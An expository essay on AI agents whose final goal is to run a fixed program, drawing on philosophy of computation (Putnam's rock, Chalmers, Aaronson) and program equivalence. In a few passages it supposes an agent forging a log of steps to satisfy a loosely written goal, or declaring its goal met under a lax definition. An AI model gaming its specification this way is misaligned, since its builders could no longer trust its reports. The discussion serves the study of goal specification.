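# Agents whose goal is to run a fixed program faithfully

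## What it would mean for an agent to want a program run

A goal-program is a fixed computer program that an agent wants to have run, exactly as written, as its final goal. The agent values everything else, from electricity to its own survival, only as far as it helps the program run. The term comes from the AI safety researcher Tamsin Leake, who proposed in 2022 to give an AI one program to run as its ultimate goal, in the hope, as Leake wrote in *goal program bricks*, that running it would realize human values. A fixed program could carry its writers' values without the AI having to understand them, whereas a goal made of human concepts depends on how the AI interprets those concepts. Orthogonal, Leake's research organisation, argued in 2023 that such concepts break and change as an AI learns.

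The phrase "wants the program run" can mean at least three different things, and a very small program is enough to show how they differ.

### Programs, states and traces

A program is a finite list of instructions, and its input is the data it starts from. The state of a running program is the current value of every variable, plus the place it has reached in the instructions. *Computation and State Machines*, by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2008), describes this mathematically. S is the set of all states the machine could be in, I is the set of states it may start from, and N is a relation that contains the pair ⟨s, t⟩ whenever the machine can pass from s to t in one step. A run is a sequence of states that begins with a state in I. Every consecutive pair in it belongs to N, and it can end only in a state that has no successor. Lamport calls such a sequence a behaviour, also known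 as an execution trace. When no state has more than one successor, the machine is deterministic, and a deterministic program together with its input has exactly one trace.

The small program sets x to 0. It then does the following a million times: it replaces x with the remainder when 3x + 1 is divided by 7. Finally, it prints x.

Each step multiplies x by 3, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 7. Starting from 0, x becomes 1, 4, 6, 5, 2 and then 0 again, so it repeats every six steps. A million is 6 × 166,666 + 4, so after a million steps x has the same value as after four, and the program prints 5.

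If we put this program into Lamport's form and let the states be just the values of x, the machine would never stop, because every value has a successor. The machine needs a counter to stop after a million steps, so its state is a pair ⟨x, k⟩, where k is the number of steps so far. The trace starts at ⟨0, 0⟩ and ends at ⟨5, 1,000,000⟩, and its 1,000,001 states are all different. We can hide k, in Lamport's sense of declaring that part of the state does not belong to the computation, and then the visible trace is the same six numbers over and over. The program does not determine which of these descriptions is right.

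The size of a step is open in the same way. Lamport asks how many steps a computer takes to execute a single line that multiplies two variables and stores the result. It could be one, or two (multiply, then store), or three if reading each variable counts separately. For an ordinary sequential program, Lamport regards the choice as fairly arbitrary, because the output is the same. In the small program, someone could count multiplying, adding and taking the remainder as separate steps, and the trace would then have three million steps. An agent that wants every step to occur can't ignore this choice as a programmer can, because what counts as a step is part of what it wants.

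### Agents, utilities and terminal goals

An agent is anything that chooses actions for the sake of what they bring about. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, sets out an idealized version with four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function that assigns each outcome a number, and a function that gives the probability of each outcome under each action. The expected utility of an action A is then

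EU(A) = Σ U(O) · P(O | A), summed over all outcomes O,

and the agent picks the action for which this is largest. In Yudkowsky's example a sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0; she survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. The expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, so the agent gives her the penicillin.

The sister's life is a terminal goal, meaning that the agent wants it for its own sake. The penicillin has only instrumental value, because the agent wants it for what it expects the drug to do and would stop wanting it on learning that the drug was poison. Most people who run programs value them instrumentally. A firm runs its payroll software to get the staff paid, and would switch to other software that did this more cheaply.

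Wanting a program run as a terminal goal is odder, but nothing about intelligence seems to rule it out. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose sole final goal is to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely. He defends the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is about logical possibility, and Bostrom adds that it does not imply that anyone could easily build a very capable agent with a goal of their choosing. He does think that a simple goal like the pi one would be easier to build in than human-like values. That may be true, but the pi goal is less simple than its wording suggests. Many different programs produce the digits of pi, and "calculate" doesn't settle whether the agent must use a particular one or may copy digits from a book.

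### Three things the agent might want

An agent that "wants the small program run" might have an output goal, which is that the correct answer, 5, exist in print somewhere. It might have a trace goal, which is that every state from ⟨0, 0⟩ to ⟨5, 1,000,000⟩ occur in order, each arising from the one before. Or it might have a machine goal, which is about a particular physical object, such as the computer in a certain office. The agent would then want one memory cell in that computer to take on the voltages that stand for 0, 1, 4, 6 and so on, through a million changes, and the printer beside the computer to print 5.

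| What the agent does | Output goal | Trace goal | Machine goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps through the program on the office computer | met | met | met |
| Steps through it on a computer elsewhere | met | met | not met |
| Divides a million by 6 and prints 5 | met | not met | not met |
| Drives the office memory cell from outside with a repeating six-beat signal, then prints 5 | met | disputable | met |

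The agents soon behave differently. One with an output goal has nothing left to do after printing 5, and if it finds the answer on a slip of paper, it need not compute anything. An agent with a trace goal has to go through the program's steps, but it can use any hardware, run at any speed, and stop for a week in the middle. An agent with a machine goal has reason to post a guard on the office, because a fire there would make its goal impossible to achieve, even if a machine in the next building ran the program perfectly. The signal in the last row is a difficult case because the right voltages appear in the right order, yet nothing multiplies by 3 and no voltage causes the next.

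The shortcut involves neither laziness nor bad faith, because an agent with an output goal and an agent with a trace goal both maximize expected utility and differ only in their utility functions. Suppose that hardware faults give the long run a 0.99 chance of finishing correctly, that the single division is correct with probability 0.9999, and that success has utility 1 and failure 0. The agent with an output goal divides, since that has an expected utility of 0.9999 and the long run only 0.99. For the agent with a trace goal, dividing has an expected utility of 0 and the long run still has 0.99, so it steps through the program.

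These agents can also behave alike for a long time, during which an observer could not tell which is which. If the agent with the output goal has not noticed that x repeats, stepping through the program is the best method it knows, and it will do so as patiently as the other. In Yudkowsky's scheme, instrumental value depends on beliefs, so this agent loses its reason to keep stepping once it believes that the values repeat every six steps.

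The essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that all behaviour can be modelled as maximizing some expected utility, so a utility function that fits an agent does not show that the agent has a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems both with inferring goals from behaviour and with looking for them inside the agent. One measure based on behaviour gives unintuitive results in some cases and is impossible to compute in others. It is much easier to stipulate that an agent has a trace goal than to find out whether an existing agent has one.

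The same ambiguity arises without utility functions. *On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) proposes replacing them with goal-models, which represent how an agent wants the world to be and are built like its representation of how the world is. Ngo describes the idea as unfinished. Someone would still have to choose whether the wanted world in a goal-model contains a printed 5, a million steps, or a particular computer at work.

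### Whether printing 5 counts as running the program

Suppose the agent divides a million by 6, notes the remainder, counts four places round the cycle and prints 5. In everyday software engineering, this is a good way to run the program. The chapter *General principles* in a draft of the standard for the C++ programming language defines a program's meaning using an abstract machine, but requires a real implementation to match only that machine's observable behaviour, such as the data it writes to files. Programmers call this the "as-if" rule. A compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) could detect the cycle, replace the loop with a single instruction to print 5, and still conform to the standard.

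A C++ programmer can require more by marking x as "volatile". Every access to x must then strictly follow the rules of the abstract machine, so the loop has to stay. This exception gives the programmer something like a trace goal, but only a partial one, because the rule covers only reading and writing x. A processor that looked up the successor of 4 in a seven-line table, without multiplying anything, would still comply.

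Libraries for generating random numbers contain a trick similar to the agent's. Many generators are built around the same kind of rule as the small program (multiply, add, take a remainder), with much larger numbers, and their users sometimes want to skip ahead. NumPy, a widely used scientific computing library, has a function that moves one such generator forward "as-if" a given number of draws had occurred. The manual page *Pcg64.Advance Method*, for the same operation in another library, describes the jump as equivalent to making every call, and gives its running time as proportional to the logarithm of the number of calls.

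The method also works on the small program, and it doesn't depend on noticing the cycle. Applying the rule twice gives 3(3x + 1) + 1 = 9x + 4, which is 2x + 4 modulo 7, so this single rule covers two steps. Applying the two-step rule twice gives 4x + 5, which covers four steps and takes 0 straight to 5. Nineteen such doublings, and six further combinations to make up the exact total, give one rule for all million steps. Applying it leaves the generator in the same state as the long run would, with the same output from then on, so the jump and the run differ only in what happens in between.

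An agent with a trace goal cares about the steps between a program's input and its output. Lamport illustrates how little the output reveals about those steps with three short programs that compute 7!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 7. One multiplies upwards in a loop, one multiplies downwards in a loop, and the third defines each factorial in terms of the one below it. The third performs the same multiplications as the first, passing through 2, 6, 24, 120 and 720, while the second goes from 7 to 42, 210, 840 and 2,520. The second is therefore the odd one out, though computer scientists usually pick the third because its code looks different. All three print 5,040 only because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. If they subtracted instead of multiplying, their outputs would no longer all match.

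By this standard, the agent that divided has run a different program, whose trace is a few steps long. The agent could object that it had to go around the cycle once to discover it, so every transition x ever makes did take place. This is true if the state is x alone, but if the state also includes the counter k, nearly all of the pairs ⟨x, k⟩ never occurred. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what counts as part of the state, which whoever wrote the goal may never have considered.

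### What has to be settled

A trace goal needs a standard for when two computations are the same. If every detail had to match, almost no real computer would qualify, since two processors rarely break an instruction into the same smaller operations. Requiring only the same output (extensional equivalence, when it holds for every input) would permit the division. A usable standard has to lie somewhere between these. The goal also needs an account of what makes hardware pass through a program's states at all, the question that made the office memory cell hard to classify.

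A second difficulty is preventing the agent from cheating. In Yudkowsky's scheme, utility attaches to outcomes, so an agent that wants its son to be alive does not aim for a future in which it merely believes he is. Likewise, an agent that really had a trace goal would gain nothing by forging a log of a million steps. But its builders have to specify the goal somehow, and if the best they can write is "the log shows a million steps", then the agent wants such a log, and forging one satisfies its goal.

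Yudkowsky's ideal agent has a probability for every outcome, and an ideal reasoner of the usual kind also knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it would know about the 5 from reading the instructions, before running the program. A real agent can know a program by heart and still be unsure what it will print. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of what goes wrong when theories of rational choice treat the agent as standing outside its world, uses the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. The agent could find out what the program prints by working through every step, but because the agent is made of the same kind of parts as the world around it, it is hard to say why that would not already be a run.

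## Whether a physical object is running a given program: the debate from 1988

On the simplest account, hardware runs a program if someone can pair its physical states with the program's states so that they come in the right order. In the office computer, one voltage in the memory cell stands for x = 0, another for x = 1, and so on. Whenever the machine is in a state that stands for 0, it next goes into one that stands for 1, then one that stands for 4, and the pairing holds at every later step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this the simple mapping account of implementation, where implementation is the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out.

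Any such pairing has to group physical states together. A voltage can take uncountably many values, but x can take only seven, so an engineer might let everything between 0.9 and 1.1 volts stand for 1. The simple mapping account sets no limit on this grouping, and with enough of it almost anything counts as running the small program.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam presented a theorem that every ordinary open system runs every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states and a rule that fixes which state follows which. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock. Putnam was arguing against the idea that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. If that idea were true, his theorem would imply that a rock has a mind too.

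Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's proof before attacking it. The proof's main physical premise is that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because light and gravity from a changing world keep reaching it. Putnam takes the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 and defines one physical state of a rock for each minute. The rock is in s₁ when its total state is one of those it in fact has during the first minute, in s₂ when it is one of those from the second minute, and so on. Since no total state recurs, the seven never overlap. To make the rock run an automaton that alternates between A and B, Putnam lets "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" stand for A and "s₂ or s₄ or s₆" stand for B. The rock then goes through ABABABA over the seven minutes.

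The small program is no harder. Leave the rock in the morning sun and pair its first six minutes with the first six values of x:

| Minute | State of the rock | Value of x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₁ | 0 |
| 2 | s₂ | 1 |
| 3 | s₃ | 4 |
| 4 | s₄ | 6 |
| 5 | s₅ | 5 |
| 6 | s₆ | 2 |

In the seventh minute x should be 0 again, so "s₁ or s₇" now stands for 0. If each interval lasts a millisecond instead, the rock goes through all 1,000,001 values in under seventeen minutes. By the end, 166,667 milliseconds stand for 0, and the last millisecond stands for 5.

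Only the printed output is missing, and Putnam accepted that nobody can pair inputs and outputs as freely as internal states. He made a weaker claim about automata that have inputs and outputs: any object that gives the right outputs for its inputs runs every automaton with the same outputs for the same inputs. Even if only this weaker claim were true, a box that waited seventeen minutes and printed 5 would still have run the small program, and every other program that prints 5 after the same wait.

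Many readers feel that "s₁ or s₇ or s₁₃ and so on" is not a real physical state. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it. The small program gives another reason not to rely on it. If the program's state includes the counter k, no pair ⟨x, k⟩ ever recurs, so each millisecond has its own pair and no scattered moments need to be grouped into one state. Including the counter thus makes the claim that the rock runs the program look stronger, even though the counter also showed that an agent that merely divides a million by 6 has skipped nearly the whole trace.

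Wiggershaus's *Towards a Unified Theory of Implementation* traces the underlying difficulty to Newman's 1928 objection that, given enough objects, one can always define relations among them that match any structure. Saying that a rock and a program share a structure therefore means little more than that the rock has enough states.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reached a similar result with a simpler argument. He wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because somewhere in it there is a pattern of molecular movements with WordStar's formal structure. Searle thought that a tighter definition that included causal relations among program states could probably exclude the wall, but he didn't think this would help much. In his view, computation is something an observer assigns to an object. He compared this to chairs. Nature might contain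 chair-shaped things, but nothing functions as a chair until someone uses it or regards it as one. Chalmers accepts only a weak version of this view. He agrees that an object may run several automata at once and that an observer may choose which of them to talk about, but he holds that whether the object runs a particular one is a matter of fact.

### What the rock would have done

Putnam's pairing covers only what happened to the rock during those seventeen minutes. Chalmers argues that running a program also involves what would have happened. If the object were in a state that stands for 4, it would have to move to a state that stands for 6, however it had reached the first. He calls such statements strong conditionals.

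The rock fails these requirements even for the steps it went through. If a cloud had covered the sun in the third minute, the rock would have gone into a different state, and Putnam's construction doesn't determine which one. Putnam had argued that a being with unlimited mathematical ability could work out each of the rock's states from the one before. But the being would also need to know what reaches the rock from outside during the next interval, and Chalmers points out that knowing this is almost the same as being told the next state.

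It also fails for steps that never came up. The small program's rule also covers x = 3. Since 3 × 3 + 1 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, a run that started at 3 would stay at 3. The run from 0 never reaches 3, and the rock has no state that stands for it. The office computer does have such a state, and if its memory cell is set to 3, it will still hold 3 a million steps later. The same test rules out the cell that someone drives from outside with a repeating six-beat signal. If that cell is set to 3, the next beat pushes it to whatever voltage was due anyway, so it isn't running the program.

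Chalmers criticizes Putnam's argument but then repairs it. A system passes both tests if it contains a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that goes reliably through a long series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it.

A wristwatch with a rotating ring round its face has both a clock and a dial. Suppose it shows the date and the time to the second on a 24-hour display, so it has 2,678,400 different displays in a 31-day month. Suppose also that the ring has seven marks, one for each value x could start from. With the ring at 0, the first three displays stand for ⟨0, 0⟩, ⟨1, 1⟩ and ⟨4, 2⟩. With the ring at 3, they stand for ⟨3, 0⟩, ⟨3, 1⟩ and ⟨3, 2⟩. Together, the seven settings cover every possible pair, and the watch would go from any pair to the correct next one. It completes the million steps in about eleven and a half days.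 Chalmers proves more generally that anything with a clock and a dial runs every automaton that takes no input.

Chalmers takes this result as a reason to stop describing minds as automata without inputs. The states of such an automaton form a line that never branches and ends in a cycle, or at best a few such lines, so it's no surprise that a watch can match them. Chalmers can set the result aside because he is interested in minds, which respond to the world. But a goal-program with its data already fixed is an automaton without inputs, so someone who wants one program run once on one starting value can't ignore the result.

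Adding inputs would not have completely solved the problem anyway. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs 0 with one that exhaustively tests whether each number it receives is prime, then outputs 0 regardless of the result. If the first machine also has a dial and a recorder that keeps every input, then by the definition so far it runs the second machine's program too. Chalmers calls this quite counterintuitive and sees no way to avoid it as long as states have no internal parts.

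### States with parts

Chalmers's remedy is what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, in which each state is a list of components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical object. The components must be able to vary independently, and the conditionals must hold for every combination of them.

In binary, x takes three bits: 0 is 000, 1 is 001, 4 is 100, 6 is 110, 5 is 101 and 2 is 010. An object that runs the small program in this form needs three parts that act on one another. The part for the leftmost bit must be 1 at the next step exactly when the three bits are now 001, 100 or 110, and the other two parts have similar rules. An engineer could set the parts to any of the eight combinations and check what follows. 011 should stay as it is, and 111 should go to 001 because 3 × 7 + 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The watch has a working counter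 for k, but it doesn't have three parts that act on one another in this way.

Even this definition admits a few unwanted cases. Suppose the three components hold strings of symbols, and at each step every component turns into all three strings joined end to end. Every component then carries a full record of the past, so someone can again choose a pairing to suit any program. But the strings triple in length at each step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start, and after the small program's million steps the factor has 477,122 digits, so no such object could exist. Chalmers still thinks the definition ought to exclude it, perhaps by requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details to others.

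The definition may also be too strict. Ordinary computers move data around in memory and keep track of it with pointers, so x may have no fixed region of its own. Chalmers suggests first showing that the hardware runs a more complicated automaton, and then showing purely mathematically that this automaton contains the simpler one.

A harder question is whether steps that never happen should matter. Chalmers mentions a puzzle of Maudlin's from 1989 about blocking a connection that plays no part in what a system is currently doing. In the office computer, this could be a wire that carries current only when x is 3. With the wire cut, the run from 0 goes as before, each voltage still causes the next, and the machine still reaches 5. Yet by Chalmers's definition, it has stopped running the automaton. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that even if not every open system runs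 every automaton, over a finite stretch of time each one does run the trace of a given automaton as it executes a program.

A defender of computational theories of mind can reply to Bishop that a mind is more than a trace. An agent with a trace goal has no such reply ready, because its goal is about a trace. Its builders could require that each actual state cause the next, without applying this requirement to idle wires. That would exclude the rock and keep the computer with the cut wire, which seems right. But the builders would then need an account of causation that doesn't reintroduce all the conditionals about what would have happened.

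### Causes, functions and meanings

The encyclopedia entry lists Chalmers's approach as a causal account, one of several that keep the idea of a mapping but restrict which mappings count. The entry's example is a rock that warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3 while an observer reads the sequence as 0, 1, 0, 1. On the causal account the rock does not perform that computation, because the sun warms it and T does not cause T+1. But every object has some causal structure, so on this account every object performs some computation. That may be a problem for a theory of mind, which is supposed to set brains apart from other objects. It is not a problem for an agent whose goal is to run a fixed program, as long as the rock computes something other than that program. Nor would it be a problem for the agent if the philosopher Shagrir is right that the available theories allow one object to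 run several complex automata at the same time, since the agent needs only one of them to be the right one.

In 2024, Anderson and Piccinini proposed a stricter test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the robust mapping account. Knowing the exact physical state should tell an observer no more about the course of the computation than knowing the computational state does. The rock fails this condition because its physical state at T+2 shows that it is on its second 0, while the computational state 0 could be either the first or the second. The small program passes if the counter is part of its state, because the computational state then also gives the position in the run. In that case the rock would have to fail another of their conditions, which requires physical subsystems with states for every value of every variable. The rock has no separate subsystems that hold x and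 k.

Other philosophers look at what the parts of an object are for. On the mechanistic account, a computing system is an organized mechanism whose components have the function of processing signals according to rules that don't depend on what the signals are made of. A rock has no components with functions, so it computes nothing. This account also makes sense of mistakes. If a stray particle flips a bit halfway through and the office computer prints 2, the causal account implies that the machine ran some other program flawlessly, while the mechanistic account implies that it was running the small program and went wrong, which is how its owner would describe it. The run fails a trace goal under either description, but the mechanistic one at least gives the agent's builders terms for saying whether a run with one repaired error is good enough.

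On the semantic account, only representations can compute. This includes the voltages in the office computer, which stand for numbers, but excludes the warmth of the rock. Critics reply that computer science defines its machines without mentioning what their symbols mean, and supporters disagree about where meaning comes from. According to the entry, if anything can be freely interpreted as representing anything, then everything again computes everything. The mechanistic account runs the same risk if functions are a matter of interpretation. Wiggershaus defends a view on which people make a physical system compute by using it as a tool and ascribing functions to it. This describes office computers well, and there is normally no dispute about who their users are, but an agent whose goal is to run a program would be a user too.

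### An agent with a lax definition

Suppose the builders write the goal in the simple mapping sense, so that utility is 1 if there is some way to pair an object's successive states, in order, with the small program's trace, and 0 otherwise. Any rock that has lain anywhere for seventeen minutes meets this condition. The probability of success is therefore 1 whatever the agent does, so every action has the same expected utility, and the agent has no reason to build a computer, protect one, or keep itself switched on. It can correctly declare the goal met before it starts, without forging anything.

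Rewarding the agent for the number of runs doesn't help, because one can divide the same seventeen minutes into milliseconds in endlessly many ways, so the number of runs has no limit. The builders also can't forbid a program, because an agent that wants one program run and another never run will find both running in the same rock.

Stricter definitions of running a program require the agent to find a more elaborate substitute. If the strong conditionals have to hold but states need no parts, a watch is enough. If running a program also depends on somebody's use of the object, the agent can decide to treat the watch as a computer. If x has to consist of three separate parts that act on one another, the simplest object that qualifies is probably a small circuit that does the arithmetic, so the agent might as well run the program.

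An agent is tempted to adopt a lax definition of running a program when its goal uses the word "run" but leaves other parts of the agent to decide what counts as running. An agent whose goal already contains a strict definition gains nothing from a lax one.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

Even where the watch passes the test, it is a suspect case, because x is computed entirely in the mapping. After eleven and a half days, for example, the watch displays a date and a time. To get a value of x from this, the user has to count the seconds that have passed, divide by 6 and look up the remainder in the cycle.

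In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) bases a general reply on this. Philosophers had used waterfalls in the same way as Putnam's rock, and Aaronson shows how easy it is to describe a waterfall as computing something. Suppose the waterfall has n possible starting states s₁, …, sₙ, and the laws of physics take each sᵢ to a different final state tᵢ. For any rearrangement σ of the numbers from 1 to n, we can label each sᵢ with i and each tᵢ with σ(i), and the waterfall has then "computed" σ, which might encode good chess moves.

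Aaronson then points out that to play chess with the waterfall, someone would need a fast procedure for turning a position into a starting state of the waterfall, and another for reading a good move off the final state. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedures would solve the chess problem themselves. He conjectures that for every chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that needs similar time and memory but no waterfall. If this is right, waterfalls contribute nothing to playing chess, and that fact doesn't depend on any observer's opinion.

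A sceptic could object that Aaronson has assumed what he wanted to prove, because his argument depends entirely on a "reasonable" way of writing down the waterfall's states. Aaronson replies that every computational problem comes with such an assumption. For example, factoring whole numbers would be trivial if people wrote every number as a list of its prime factors, but nobody concludes from this that factoring is easy.

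Complexity theorists had met the same trick when they tried to define the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by some fixed power of the input's length. A natural definition counts a problem L in P among the hardest if a program of that speed, given answers to L, could solve any other problem in P. But the program can ignore those answers and solve the other problem by itself, so every problem in P qualifies. Theorists therefore restrict the program, commonly by allowing it working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, which is too little to store a copy of the input. Aaronson applies the same reasoning to waterfalls, arguing that saying two computations are equivalent has content only if the translation between them fits into a model of computation too weak to solve either problem by itself.

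This rule gives an awkward result for the small program, because the watch still passes. Translating the watch's state into x requires finding a remainder on division by 6, which a machine can do digit by digit with a small, fixed amount of memory, well within the logarithmic limit. The program is so easy that a translator too weak to be useful for chess can do all of it. If a program's millionth state could be reached only through the 999,999 before it, the translator would have to compute those steps itself. The agent's program would then be run, but by the translator rather than the watch.

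Complexity classes also describe families of problems whose inputs grow without limit, whereas a goal-program on fixed data is a single case. Aaronson discusses this difficulty using chess. Perfect play on the ordinary board might take 10⁶⁰ steps, but the theory formally counts this as easy because the number is constant. He replies that results about growing inputs usually do explain what happens at ordinary sizes. That is a fair reply for chess, but the builders of a goal-program need to judge one finite run, and a big enough table can hold all of it. They would have to set specific limits on, for example, the number of bits needed to write down the mapping and the number of steps it uses on each state. The encyclopedia mentions a 2019 proposal of this type by Millhouse, which favours mappings for which a short program can produce the computational description from the physical one.

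### A run that nobody can find

Encryption makes it hard to say what "an efficient mapping" should mean. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a machine run arbitrary computations on encrypted data without decrypting it. In *My long, complexity-theoretic journey*, Aaronson described Craig Gentry's first proposal for such a scheme as possibly the biggest cryptographic breakthrough in decades.

To run the small program this way, the key holder encrypts the starting value 0 and gives the result to an operator. The operator applies a public procedure that turns an encrypted x into an encrypted remainder of 3x + 1, and repeats this until it has been done a million times. The key holder decrypts the last result and reads 5. The operator sees only random-looking strings. Gentry's scheme is probabilistic, meaning that each value has many possible encryptions, so the operator can't see x return to 0 every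 six steps. If the key holder had encrypted 3 instead, x would have stayed at 3 throughout, and the operator would have done the same work without noticing a difference.

Aaronson's *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* credits his former student Andy Drucker with asking what follows if the encrypted program is a simulation of someone's brain and the only key is hidden. In October 2025 Jessica Taylor built a longer argument on this case. Taylor asks whether the encrypted mind would be conscious, but the central steps of the argument depend only on the idea that a program is running.

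Taylor assumes that an ordinary computer can run a mind, and that some form of homomorphic encryption can resist any physically possible computer, which nobody has proved. At first, a machine carries out the encrypted computation with the key beside it. The encryption then hides nothing in practice and is just one more layer of software. Decrypting the output gives everything a plain run would have given, and it would be odd to get all those results if the program had never run. Moving the key a centimetre away surely doesn't stop the program, and neither does another centimetre, so the key can be moved in small steps until it is a light year away. If the key is then destroyed, nothing changes at the machine, and no signal of the loss could reach it for a year. So if the program was running before, it is still running. Yet even someone with a complete description of the machine's physical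 state has no efficient way to work out what it is doing.

Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say at what point the run stopped. Someone who thinks the key must be nearby has to say at what distance the run ended, and why bringing the key back would start it again. If the run ended when the key was destroyed, then what a computer is doing here depends on an event a light year away. It is easier to deny that encrypted runs ever count, but that implies that a customer who decrypts a correct answer got it from a machine that never ran the program.

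A commenter under *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, an earlier discussion of Drucker's case, made the point with a story set in an office. Two encrypted simulations of the same design are running when an employee gets water on the key to one of them. The other simulation reports its result on time. The employees conclude that the only thing lost is the ability to prove what the first simulation was doing.

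Taylor concludes that either some facts about minds can't be efficiently derived even from everything that is real, or reality contains more computing power or more information than physics does. Taylor favours the view that reality exceeds physics, without claiming to know in which way. The commenters mostly attack this metaphysical conclusion. One argues that the state of the air and the light fixes how a rainbow looks, and that nobody infers that rainbows go beyond physics, even if there is no fast way to calculate their look from the molecules. Taylor answers that it's unclear whether the rainbow calculation is hard at all, while encryption is designed to be hard to break. Another commenter suggests that an all-knowing observer could build a causal model of the encrypted machine as easily as of any other. The reply is that a model of the hardware is easy to build, but without the key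 the observer can't use it to tell even whether the program is in a similar state at two different times. A third proposes that the observer encrypt a copy of itself with the public key and examine the program from within. That may well work, though whatever the copy found out would also be encrypted.

As far as running a program goes, the rainbow reply seems right, and it shows how to read the restriction on mappings. Aaronson's rule limits how much work a mapping may do, but not how hard the mapping is to find. A mapping with the lost key written into it can decrypt a state quickly, using the same procedure whichever program is running, so it does none of the program's work. This mapping exists mathematically whether or not anybody has it, and under it the encrypted machine runs the small program. The machine can also pass Chalmers's tests. If the three bits are encrypted separately and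 kept in separate places, and an encrypted 3 is swapped in, x stays at 3. Godfrey-Smith's 2009 proposal would exclude this case, because it requires the physical states that stand for one computational state to resemble one another, and different encryptions of 0 have no visible resemblance.

However, if a mapping counts merely because it exists, the rock's mapping counts too. It is much longer than a decryption key, which might take a few thousand bits however long the program runs, because it has to describe the rock's state in each of a million separate milliseconds. In the same earlier discussion, a commenter proposed that an encrypted mind's weight should fall exponentially with the length of its key. An agent whose utility worked this way would have a strong reason to run its program unencrypted.

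Another participant saw a danger in counting encrypted runs at all. If the machine could keep going without even the public key, an operator could start it on arbitrary strings, and each of the 2ᴺ possible N-bit keys would decrypt the run into a different valid history. The operator would get exponentially many runs for work proportional to N. The commenter took this as a sign that such encryption can't work without the public key. When someone asked about a computation that two keys decrypt differently, Taylor replied that nearly all short keys would turn it into noise. Codebreakers rely on much the same fact, since a message far longer than its key almost never has two sensible readings. So an agent that says its program is running on a noisy machine may be right, and a short key would be good evidence for it, but without the key the agent's builders can't efficiently tell that machine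 from one running something else.

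## When a rewritten program is still the same computation: from 1997

A computer seldom runs the text its programmers wrote, even when everyone agrees on which program it is running. A compiler may have renamed variables, reordered calculations or restructured loops when translating the text into machine code. An agent whose goal is to run a fixed program has to know which of these changes leave it the same program, or it can't tell an ordinary translation from a different program.

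### The same text or the same output

The strictest standard would be identical text. An extra space or a comment would make a new program, and no machine code could count as the small program, because machine code looks nothing like the text. The loosest standard in common use is extensional equivalence, which requires only the same output on every input. Doubrovinski (2026), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, shows how loose this is with programs that find the set of links with the lowest total weight that joins all the points of a network. One works fast and another tries every possible set of links, yet the two are extensionally equivalent. The small program takes no input, so it is extensionally equivalent to every program that prints 5 and stops, including the single instruction "print 5".

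Extensional equivalence is also undecidable. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute rather than how they compute it, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Printing 5 and stopping is one such property. Given any program P, we can write a new program that runs P, discards the result, and then prints 5 and stops. The new program is equivalent to one that just prints 5 and stops exactly when P eventually stops. A general test for equivalence would therefore also be a general test for whether programs stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such test exists.

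Rice's theorem rules out a test for extensional equivalence that works for all programs, but the agent could limit itself to rewrites it can prove correct, and would then miss only some harmless ones. The bigger problem is that extensional equivalence is too loose a standard, because an agent that accepts any program with the same outputs for the same inputs has a goal only about outputs.

### Matching states with states

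Other standards fall between these extremes and compare what two programs do as they run. Lamport's 1997 paper *Processes are in the Eye of the Beholder* compares two programs for a ring buffer, which is a row of N slots that passes items on in the order they arrived. One program has two processes, one that puts items in and one that takes them out. The other has N processes, each in charge of one slot. Lamport translated both programs into logical formulas, proved the formulas equivalent, and concluded that the difference between two processes and four is no more fundamental than the difference between 2 + 2 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.

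Gurevich and Huggins (1997) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Equivalence Is In The Eye Of The Beholder*, that the right notion of equivalence depends on what one wants to ignore. Equivalence might require the same output, the same output with the same time complexity, or the same output in exactly the same time. It might also require that an observer of the run could detect no difference, in which case it depends on what the observer can look at. They proved that the two ring buffers are equivalent in a strong sense. Their states can be matched so that whenever one program can make a move, the other can make a corresponding move, and the two arrive at matching states again.

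The paper then lists ways the two programs still differ. The first counts with numbers that grow forever, while the second uses single bits, so only the first will eventually fail on a machine with little memory. The first program's processes share N + 2 memory locations and the second's share 2N, which matters if sharing takes a lot of resources.

Computer scientists call a matching of this general kind a bisimulation. It pairs states of one machine with states of another so that the starting states are paired and paired states look alike to an observer. Whenever either machine can take a step from a paired state, the other must be able to take a step that leaves the two new states paired. Suppose someone rewrites the small program so that its counter runs down from a million instead of up from 0, and the observer sees only x. Pairing ⟨x, k⟩ with ⟨x, 1,000,000 − k⟩ gives a bisimulation,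 so by this standard the change makes no difference.

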